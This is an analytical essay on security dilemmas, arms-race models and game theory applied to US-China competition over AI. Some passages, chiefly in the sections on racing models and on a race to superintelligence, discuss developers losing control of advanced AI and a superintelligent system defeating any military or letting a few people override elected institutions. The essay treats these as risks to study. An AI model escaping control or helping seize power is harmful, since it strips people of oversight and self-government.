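In the spiral model, states A and B are both afraid, and A treats B's response to its arms as proof that it was right to worry. Threats make matters worse, and a concession might calm both sides. In the deterrence model, B is an aggressor testing A's resolve. If A gives way, B concludes that A is weak and demands more, so A should stand firm. Either policy does harm if A has misread B. Many people in Britain thought that better diplomacy could have prevented the First World War, and this made them too ready to see Hitler as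 a man with limited grievances.

Jervis uses a 1949 Senate exchange about the NATO treaty to show how officials who are sure of their own good intentions come to treat a rival's fear as evidence of guilt. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any country that considered the treaty a threat should remember the biblical saying about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. On this reasoning, a Soviet objection could only mean that the Soviets were guilty.

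A state often can't tell from a rival's weapons whether the rival is an aggressor or only wants security, and both kinds of rival will give the same assurances. A state could prove its good intentions by giving up something an aggressor would keep, but that might leave it defenceless if its rival is an aggressor. Montgomery (2006) points out in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that this problem remains even when defence has the advantage over attack. Every state then buys defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little, and only a large concession will convince anyone. He concludes that a state can safely reveal peaceful motives only when offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart and neither attack nor defence has the advantage, which must be a rare combination.

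In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser (1997) accepts most of Jervis's framework but finds gaps in it. He notes that a rival's response explains why a state loses the safety it gained by arming, but not why it should end up less safe than when it began. He also rejects the idea that uncertainty leads governments to assume the worst, because uncertainty alone gives them no new information and so no reason to change their estimate of a rival.

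Glaser's answer depends on what arming reveals about a state's motives. He calls a state greedy if it would expand even when it was safe. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is greedy. B also thinks that a greedy A would certainly build new missiles, while a peaceful A would build them half the time, depending on whether it feared B. When A builds the missiles, B should raise its estimate to about 33 percent. Neither state has reasoned badly, but B is now more hostile. B is also less safe, so it may start to think that a buffer zone is worth taking. A can therefore end up worse off than if it had not built the missiles.

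Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024) applies the distinction between greedy and insecure states to China and Russia. The usual advice for dealing with a greedy state is to strengthen one's forces, show resolve and try to weaken it economically. Glaser argues that the choice is much less simple if the state is insecure, because the same measures may add to its fear. A state can also be both greedy and insecure.

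### Can anyone measure the balance?

Critics object that scholars disagree about what the offence-defence balance is, and that nobody could measure it. In reply, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. An analyst works this out by estimating how a campaign would go if both sides used their forces well. Military planners already make such estimates, which don't require sorting weapons into offensive and defensive types.

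The reply shows that the balance between offence and defence can be measured in principle, but planners often estimate it poorly. After the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours, analysts at first thought that cheap anti-tank missiles had given the advantage back to the defence. Closer study left them unsure, and Jervis declined to say whether the conventional weapons of his day favoured offence or defence.

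Scholars also disagree about whether the offence-defence balance predicts war. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, and Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, defends the causal role of the balance with further historical cases. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found that the frequency of war over long periods conflicts with the theory. He suggests that a war's outcome is harder to foresee when attack is strong, so cautious leaders may decide not to start one. The years from 1660 to 1740 support his doubts, since fortresses were strong yet Louis XIV was at war for much of his reign. The balance seems more useful for explaining what governments fear in a crisis than for predicting how many wars a century will have.

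### Where AI fits

Most AI belongs in the top row of the table. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help someone repair the flaw or exploit it, and an outsider looking at a data centre sees the same chips in both cases. The column depends on the use, so AI as a whole doesn't belong in any one of the four worlds.

Governments will find it hard even to agree on who is ahead in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. They report fears that AI could help attackers design biological weapons, find an enemy's submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat the threats to submarines and missiles even if the attacker had superintelligence, meaning AI that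 far exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. But even a groundless fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack, as mistaken beliefs did in 1914.

Brown's *An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics*, an early student study of American and Chinese speeches and policy documents, concluded that the two countries' competition over AI was not yet a security dilemma but might become one. Rendall and his co-authors think China still doesn't appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush to get there first could give Beijing a reason to start. Competition can also do harm without involving weapons. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments are dropping safety rules for fear of falling behind, and that this leaves all of them more vulnerable.

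### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that whether AI favours attack or defence can change as both sides invest more, even if neither gains on the other, so the question may not have the single answer people usually expect. For example, a wall along half a border achieves little, because an attacker will go around it. Doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as valuable.

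In their model of an invasion, the attacker chooses where to strike and the defender has to spread its forces along the whole front. Suppose the front has ten possible points of attack, at most one unit of troops can fight at each, and the attacker needs a local advantage of more than two to one to break through. If each side has two units, the defender can put only 0.2 at each point. The attacker puts one unit at each of two points, and the equivalent of 1.2 units gets through. If each side has five units, the defender has 0.5 at every point and nothing gets through. The two sides are evenly matched in both cases, but the defence does better when both armies are larger.

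The same thing happens with software. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender independently finds and fixes *D*. The attacker can then expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N* usable flaws. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows about |
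|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender both search little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both helps the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has few left to use. Better AI tools amount to more searching by both sides, so on this model they could help attackers for some years and defenders after that. The change comes sooner if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

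The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Programmers keep adding new flaws, and the defence wins only if it finds flaws faster than they are added. The model also assumes that defenders fix flaws as soon as they find them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is concerned with organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, which can leave a widely known flaw open for months. However, an attacker may need to get past several layers of protection, which *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists among the defender's advantages. If each layer independently stops nine attempts in ten, one more layer cancels out a tenfold increase in attempts.

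### Cyber operations and other military uses

A contest over computer networks depends on more than the number of flaws. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out that attackers need only one success and can choose the target and the time. But defenders outnumber them, an attack takes time to carry out, and a government that attacks another risks escalation. AI will probably affect these advantages unevenly. A fast model removes some of the protection defenders had when attacks were slow, but it doesn't make escalation any less dangerous.

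Defenders also need more reliable tools than attackers do. An attacker can use a model that fails nine times in ten, but a hospital can't install a patch that might shut down its machines. In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), CNAS warns defenders against relying too much on automation and argues that neither side is bound to gain from AI. The advantage will vary from tool to tool, and decisions about research and deployment can shape it.

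Telling attack from defence is hard on a network too. A state may break into a rival's computers only to learn what the rival is planning, but it could use the same access to do damage, and the rival may not know which it intends. Cyber operations therefore belong in the top row of Jervis's table. On Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, they would move from the left column to the right if defenders' tools became good enough to find most flaws. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government that has not noticed a break-in could enter a confrontation overestimating its own strength, and both sides might then expect to win.

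Conclusions about software do not automatically apply to other military uses of AI. A programmer can fix a flaw once and send the repair to every copy of the program, but a general cannot close gaps in a front line this way. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in other conflicts where gaps let an attacker in at first, but the defender can eventually cover every point of attack and will win wherever it is fully prepared. They think defence against drone swarms may meet these conditions but missile defence is unlikely to, and they leave attacks with pathogens for later work. The pattern could even reverse for submarines, which survive by hiding, because heavy investment in sensors and AI might favour the side searching for them.

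Jervis and Glaser were trying to explain the taking of territory, and breaking into a network is not the same thing. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Erik Gartzke, a political scientist who has argued that easy cyberattacks could help states defend themselves on land or at sea. If he is right, an advantage for attackers on networks need not put a country's borders at greater risk.

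## What arms races do, in models and in history

When two states keep arming in response to each other, the build-up can level off or continue to grow. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist known for his mathematics of weather, began writing equations for this process while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. The equations expressed a common view of that war's causes, shared by Sir Edward Grey, that great armaments lead inevitably to war. They reached a wide audience only in 1960, seven years after Richardson's death, with the book *Arms and Insecurity*.

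### Richardson's equations

Let *x* be the arms of state A and *y* the arms of state B. The equations give the speed at which each changes:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

In the first line, A builds more when B has more arms, and *a* measures how strongly A reacts. A builds less when it already has many arms, because they are expensive, and *m* measures how much this expense slows A down. The last term, *g*, is A's grievance, which leads A to arm regardless of how many arms B has. The second line describes B in the same way.

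If B permanently adds one unit of arms, A will in time add *a/m* of a unit. B will then respond by adding *b/n* of that amount, or *ab/mn* of a unit. If *mn* exceeds *ab*, this fraction is less than one, so each round is smaller than the last and the race settles. If *ab* exceeds *mn*, each round is larger.

For example, if *a* and *b* are 1, *m* and *n* are 2, and *g* and *h* are 3, arms stay level once each side has 3 units. At that point, the rival's arms add 3 to each side's rate of building, grievance adds another 3, and cost subtracts 6. If *a* and *b* are 3 instead, the rival's arms and grievance together add 12 at 3 units each, while cost still subtracts 6, so both sides keep building. The table shows each side's arms if both start with none.

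| Time | Weak reactions (a = b = 1) | Strong reactions (a = b = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 19 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 57 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 442 |

Grievances affect the level at which a race settles, but not whether it settles. One nervous state also won't make a race escalate without limit if its rival is calm. With the same costs and grievances, a state with a reaction of 4 facing one with a reaction of 0.5 will settle at 9 units, and its rival at 3.75.

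A third state can prevent a balance that any two of the states could reach by themselves. If a third, identical state joins the two in the weak-reaction example, each state reacts to two rivals. The pressure from the rivals' arms then exactly cancels the restraint from cost, and the grievances keep all three states building forever.

Richardson wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They leave out weighing threats, bargaining and deciding to attack, so growth without limit need not mean war. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead. Richardson also left open what *x* and *y* measure, so the model is hard to refute but easy to apply to budgets, warships or even hostility.

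He tested it on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took the accelerating growth as support. But spending can also accelerate because arms manufacturers and generals at home push for it, or because both sides fear a third country. Smith reports that most surveys of later research find little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both countries became nuclear powers.

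### More weapons or better ones

In *Arms Races* (1958), Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist, defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in the quantity or quality of armaments by two states or coalitions, caused by conflicting purposes or mutual fears. He thought the outcome of a race depended largely on whether the two sides were building more weapons or better ones.

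An arms race in quantity takes a growing share of a country's money and people. To justify the sacrifice, governments stir up hostility towards the rival, and eventually the public may prefer a settlement or a war to more taxes. The side with more resources and determination usually gets ahead and stays there.

A race in quality burdens the public less than a race in numbers, because the two sides mainly choose how quickly to replace old weapons with new ones. It also tends to narrow the gap between them, since each new weapon reduces the value of what the leader has already built. Before Britain introduced the Dreadnought, a faster battleship armed entirely with big guns, it had 63 battleships to Germany's 26. By 1908 it had authorised 12 of the new type to Germany's 9. Huntington still thought Britain was right to go first, because other navies were about to build such ships.

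He also argued that a race is most dangerous near the beginning, when neither side knows how the other will respond. A state that responds late may be in the most danger, as Britain and France were in the 1930s, because its rival is tempted to attack before losing its lead. If the first few rounds pass without war, both sides come to expect regular increases in arms and the danger falls.

The Federation of American Scientists reprinted the article in 1987, and its editors worked out how the races on Huntington's list had ended. Of the twelve races other than the American-Soviet one, which was still going on, five ended in war after an average of about 5 years, three ended in arms control after about 11, and four petered out after about 20. This fits his theory, but it is weak evidence. The five wars are the two world wars, counted once for each pair of rivals. War also cuts a race short,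 so races that end in war will tend to be brief even if length has no effect on the danger of war.

The competition in AI is partly a race in quality. Huntington thought that separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time, and he noted that the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the United States. China's lag of some months in AI looks similar. But companies also compete in quantity, by buying chips and building data centres, and the United States is far ahead there. The tendency towards equality that Huntington described could also fail if AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead might then grow.

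### Whether arms races lead to war

Grey's view fits 1914 better than 1939. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* attributes the Second World War to the failure of Britain, France and the United States to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. Two wars are too few to show whether arms races cause wars, so political scientists studied larger numbers of cases.

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, checked 99 serious disputes between states to see whether both sides had been arming unusually fast beforehand. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 percent). That is a very large difference for this kind of research.

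Other scholars doubted both his index of arms races and his list of disputes. The First World War can count as a single war or as a separate war for each pair of enemies, and the second method gives one arms race before 1914 a great deal of weight. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate the result on disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, using a different measure of arming. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up on both sides became wars, and about three-quarters of the wars began without such a build-up.

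To find out which of these choices mattered, Susan Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, reran the test with different measures of arming and different sets of disputes. She found a significant link between arming and war in every version. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. She also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years.

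The association between arms races and war is probably real, but nobody has shown that the arming causes the wars. Two states that claim the same province may arm because they expect to fight over it, and might have fought even if they hadn't armed. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asking for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious.

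These studies start from disputes, so they leave out arms races that never produced a serious one and can't give the chance that an arms race will end in war. Nearly all the great-power wars in the data also predate nuclear weapons. For both reasons, it would be a mistake to apply Wallace's 82 percent to the United States and China.

### When arming is the right choice

Even if arms races did cause wars, a government would still have to decide whether to arm. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, therefore asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself, given its circumstances. If it is, arming is sound policy, even though the rival will respond and war may follow. A state that would have been safer holding back or seeking an agreement makes its own position worse by arming.

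By this standard, Britain and France should have armed sooner in the 1930s. Germany made the opposite mistake with its navy before 1914. Admiral Tirpitz planned a fleet that would still be smaller than Britain's, but large enough that Britain could not fight it without becoming vulnerable to France and Russia. But the fleet pushed Britain into partnership with France and Russia, the powers he had counted on to threaten a weakened Britain.

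A state can also weaken its own position by introducing a new weapon. The editors who reprinted Huntington's work point to the American decision in 1970 to put several warheads on each missile, which the Soviet Union had not yet done. Once the Soviet Union did the same, the United States' land-based missiles were out of date.

Glaser's test is harder to apply in advance. A government has to predict how its rival would respond to restraint, and the people who want the weapon are usually biased in making that prediction.

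### Two models of a race for AI

In Richardson's equations, the danger comes from accumulated weapons. In a race to build very powerful AI, developers may also cause a disaster by hurrying, for instance if they lose control of their systems.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team gets a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success less as hostility rises, and at full hostility it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

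Suppose two fully hostile teams know each other's skill and one is ahead by 0.2. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If it took more care, the other team could win by taking almost none, and would have nothing to lose by trying.

The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when skill, like safety, ranges from 0 to 1.

| Hostility and number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
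|---|---|---|---|
| Full hostility, two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Full hostility, five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half hostility, two teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Half hostility, five teams | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk rises in every column with more teams and with more hostility. It is lowest when teams know no one's skill, including their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take risks. But at half hostility, it is safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own, because a team that can see it is well ahead can be careful and still stay ahead.

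Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can lower the chance of disaster if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. If skill ranges from 0 to 5 and hostility is at half its maximum, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

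The model's result that knowing a rival's progress can make the race more dangerous is the one most likely to mislead a policymaker. In the model, even the smallest lead decides the race, so teams have a strong incentive to take slightly more risk than a close rival. If a small lead only improved the odds of winning, knowing a rival's progress could be safer than not knowing. The teams also race only once, so they can't punish each other later for taking extra risk, as rivals in repeated games can.

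*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race between two states over many rounds. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, use a weaker version of the technology that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that learns enough can use the technology without risk.

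Making the most powerful version of a technology safer can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one of their numerical examples, where hostility is fairly low, neither state uses its most powerful version as long as each use carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. If safety research brings that chance below about 17 percent, both states use it at every stage. The overall risk rises because each use is only slightly safer than before, and both states now use a version that neither used before. Once both are using it, further safety improvements reduce the danger. Safety improvements help sooner when hostility is high, since the states may already be using the riskiest version.

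Narrowing the gap between the two states can raise or lower the danger. If hostility is moderate, or the state behind has little chance of winning, it waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But if hostility is high and the state behind has technology good enough to win, it may gamble, and then the danger falls if it catches up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, summarises the paper as a warning about closely matched competitors, which leaves out the second case.

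To say which of these states China is, we would need to know how bad each government thinks losing would be, and whether a country could still win with a model some months behind the best. Nobody has measured either. The only finding here that doesn't depend on these measurements is that more hostility never lowers the danger.

Neither paper tests its model of an AI race against real developers, and there have been too few comparable races, let alone disasters, for a proper test. The models are useful for showing that some intuitions can fail, such as the idea that safety research always reduces risk. But they don't establish how often those intuitions fail in practice, and their percentages are not forecasts.

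### Whether the competition over AI is an arms race

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, and most of its uses are civilian. Scharre also applies the definition from Wallace's study, under which military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a usual 4 or 5 percent. In 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share of the budget at about 1 percent and described an "adoption competition" over which military can make good use of the technology.

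Scharre thinks the competition is dangerous, and prefers to call it a security dilemma. If one military lets machines make decisions faster, others may feel they have to do the same, until people can no longer control the pace of a war. Competition may also lead militaries to skip tests. Schedule pressure led the programme for the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a hazard that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager, however, blamed a funding deadline and did not mention a foreign rival.

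The spending test can miss races in quality, as Huntington would have noticed. These races don't usually raise military budgets, because the new weapons replace old ones. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, during the naval race with Germany that Scharre calls a classic case. A small budget for military AI is therefore poor evidence that there is no race.

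Scharre's other argument, that AI is not a weapon, has held up better. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, although it could include one in military AI. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, adds that the leading companies are seeking profit and are not building weapons. This also matters for Richardson's model, because American companies might be spending ever more on computing out of fear of each other, and that growth would look like a race with China even if China had nothing to do with it.

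*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a thesis at the University of Chicago, argues that states can also race for the things that make weapons possible, such as chips, computing power and skilled people. It calls this a latent arms race and puts most of the competition between the United States and China in that category. The term seems to fit the fight over chips, which neither government treats as an ordinary trade dispute. But a definition this broad would also cover much industrial policy that nobody calls an arms race.

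The thesis also argues that calling the competition an arms race helps to make it one. American officials use the idea of a race to argue against caution. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment between AI and people. Senator Ted Cruz has used the race with China to argue for light regulation. They might have wanted speed and light regulation anyway, but talk of a race makes their case hard to answer, because anyone who asks for more testing seems willing to lose.

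## When rivals can hold to mutual restraint

A side that slows down in a race falls behind only if its rival keeps going. Whether the two can rely on each other to slow down depends partly on whether their situation is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

### A prisoner's dilemma that repeats

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, both states race, because racing leaves each better off whatever its rival does. Neither has a reason to keep a promise of restraint. Rivals who face the same choice every year can do better. Each can hold back as long as the other does, and threaten to race forever if the other cheats.

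Let *T* be what a state gets in a round when it races and its rival holds back, *R* what each gets when both hold back, and *P* what each gets when both race. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the government is impatient or thinks the rivalry may end soon. Holding back in every round is worth *R* / (1 − *w*) in total. Cheating brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + *wP* / (1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

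w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the weight must be at least 0.5 for restraint to hold. A government with a weight of 0.8 would get 15 from restraint and 9 from cheating, so it would hold back. If *T* rises to 20 because cheating would bring a nearly decisive win, the threshold rises to about 0.89. The same government would now get 24 from cheating and still 15 from restraint, so it would race.

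Slow detection also makes cheating more attractive. If the rival needs two rounds to notice, the cheater collects *T* twice, and the thresholds rise to about 0.71 and 0.95.

The formula assumes that a state that has been cheated can still punish the cheater. AI might give one side a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. If a state could win such a lead with a single round of cheating, and then got more than *R* in every later round, it would do better by cheating however much weight it placed on the future.

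Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that when states expect to deal with each other far into the future, an agreement is easier to enforce but harder to reach, because they will live with the terms for longer and so have more reason to hold out for better ones. China would presumably bargain harder over a pact that froze the American lead in AI for thirty years than over one that froze it for two.

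### A stag hunt between nervous states

Now suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing alone 3, joint racing 2 and restraining alone 0. If a state thinks there is a chance *p* that its rival will hold back, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice if *p* is more than two thirds.

A state that prefers joint restraint to victory will therefore still race if it thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to show restraint. At 70 percent it will hold back, even though its aims are the same. Two such states can get stuck in a race that neither wants, and better information about each other could be enough to end it.

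How confident a state must be that its rival will show restraint depends heavily on how bad it would be to show restraint alone. If that outcome is worth −10 instead of 0, the state needs to be about 92 percent sure. Governments that fear permanent domination may need this much confidence even if both want mutual restraint.

### Tit for tat and its mistakes

Some rivals are in neither game but in a "deadlock", where at least one side prefers a race to mutual restraint, so there is no bargain to find. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985), Kenneth Oye repeats a warning to suspect deadlock first when states fail to cooperate. An American official who expects the US to win an open AI race safely may well have this preference. Where both sides want restraint, Oye expects it to last longer if they will keep dealing with each other, if few players are involved, and if each can recognise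 cheating and respond to it.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied how to respond to a rival's moves. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, with payoffs of 5 for cheating alone, 3 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint cheating and 0 for cooperating alone. The simplest of the 14 entries, tit for tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, even though the entrants knew the earlier results. Tit for tat never outscores the player it is facing, but it had the highest total score because it did well with other cooperative programs and left the rest little to gain by cheating.

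Governments can follow a similar rule without signing anything, a practice scholars call tacit bargaining. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. A treaty banning such tests followed within two months.

Tit for tat handles mistakes badly. The table shows two states that both follow it, after B wrongly concludes that A has raced.

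| Round | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back, but B thinks it raced | Holds back |
| 2 | Holds back | Races |
| 3 | Races | Holds back |
| 4 | Holds back | Races |

Each state is now punishing the other for the last punishment. With Axelrod's payoffs, they average 2.5 a round instead of 3, and a second mistake can leave both of them racing. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, the long-run average is 2.25, the same as if both states had chosen each move by tossing a coin. A more forgiving rule would end the retaliation sooner, but other players can exploit it. A program that retaliated only after two violations in a row would have won Axelrod's first tournament, but it came 24th in the second.

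Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, compare tacit bargaining with unilateral steps and formal negotiation, and they name four sources of uncertainty that complicate all of these in an arms race. The Cold War supplies examples of most of them:

- **Misrepresentation:** Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages.
- **Poor intelligence:** In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist.
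- **Misinterpretation:** In the 1960s some American analysts took a Soviet air-defence system near Tallinn for a missile defence.
- **Lack of control:** A government may not be able to make its own officers or companies do what it has promised.

The last two look especially troublesome for AI. An analyst could mistake a data centre serving ordinary customers for one training a forbidden model, and a company could continue work that its government had promised to stop. Tacit bargaining handles such cases poorly because the two sides have never said what would count as a violation, which a written agreement can at least define.

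### How a concession can build trust

Political scientist Andrew Kydd asked how a state could learn which game its rival is playing. In his model in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), a trustworthy state has stag hunt preferences and will return cooperation, while an untrustworthy one has prisoner's dilemma preferences and will exploit it. Friendly speeches don't reveal which type a rival is, but a concession can help reveal it if trustworthy states are more willing to risk making one.

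Suppose state B must be at least two-thirds sure that state A is trustworthy before it will hold back, and starts out 50 percent sure. A then withdraws some of its forces from the border. If a trustworthy state would always do this and an untrustworthy state would do it 30 percent of the time, B's estimate rises to 77 percent and B can hold back. If an untrustworthy state would do it 80 percent of the time, B's estimate rises only to 56 percent and the arms race continues.

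The concession has to be the right size. An aggressor will make a small one to gain more later, and a peaceful state may not dare to make a very large one. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A Soviet leader planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those divisions, so the cut was much more convincing than a promise.

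Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support for it. The result counts against the claim that states must always assume the worst, though participants in a laboratory face much lower stakes than states do.

### Whether a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They grant supporters of racing that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that, if so, racing is extremely dangerous, even for the winner.

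A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack before a superintelligence project was finished. If the project survived, its makers might lose control of a system that could defeat any military. They would have had little time to learn how to control it, because a decisive lead probably requires very rapid progress. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's elected institutions. A government that understood all this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected its rival to.

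In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it evidently gets 2 and the other gets 0, although their table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the state that holds back. A state should therefore hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so they think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

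But the numbers are based on the assumption that winning alone is worth only a fifth as much as joint restraint. The table tests this assumption by showing how dangerous racing alone would have to be for a state to prefer joint restraint, if both a disaster and life under a rival's domination are worth nothing.

| Value of a safe win, compared with joint restraint | Chance of disaster needed |
|---|---|
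| The same | Anything above 0% |
| 1.25 times as much | More than 20% |
| 2 times as much | More than 50% |
| 5 times as much | More than 80% |

Katzke and Futerman assume that states care about survival above all. Such a state gains little from dominating others, so a modest danger is enough to put it in a stag hunt. The great powers in Mearsheimer's theory would value winning more, because it would remove their rivals for good. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, though the case for a stag hunt depends heavily on that probability. A state that puts the total danger at 10 percent and values a safe win at 1.25 times joint restraint is in a prisoner's dilemma.

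Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion by starting with a prisoner's dilemma, which they take to be how supporters of racing see the situation, and changing one payoff at a time. The last column of the table below gives the confidence in the rival's restraint that each set of payoffs implies.

| Stage of the argument | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone | Confidence needed |
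|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters admit | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty |
| Cooperation reduces the dangers | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | One third |

They defend the second row partly by arguing that if racing doubles the speed of progress, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Even if researchers solved the technical problem of control, other dangers would remain, such as deliberate misuse or an attack by a frightened rival. For the third row, they argue that a small lead may not be decisive, and that a rival could shrink it by stealing the model or sabotaging the project.

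Without the final row, a state would have to be certain that its rival would hold back before restraint was even as good as racing. The row's higher value comes from cooperation, for example on safety techniques and on checking each other's compliance, so two governments that merely stopped racing would still be in the third row. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers to show only the order of the outcomes. The order is enough to identify a stag hunt, but not to determine how much trust the two sides would need.

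### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that one state's restraint may not prevent the disaster it fears. If the United States stops developing advanced AI and China continues, China could still lose control of its AI and endanger people everywhere. If China keeps control, it may gain permanent power over the United States. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival would be at stake.

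Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports this view. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. An American government that cared only about its country's survival would race, even though this endangers humanity. It could hold back only if something, such as an agreement, brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent.

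In response to the worry about safety research, supporters of racing argue that slowing down would slow that research too, because some of it needs the most capable models, both to study and to help with the work. They add that a leader well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead to proceed more cautiously. But a long lead gives a rival the most reason to attack the leader's project, and if the rival thinks it can still win, the leader has no time to spare.

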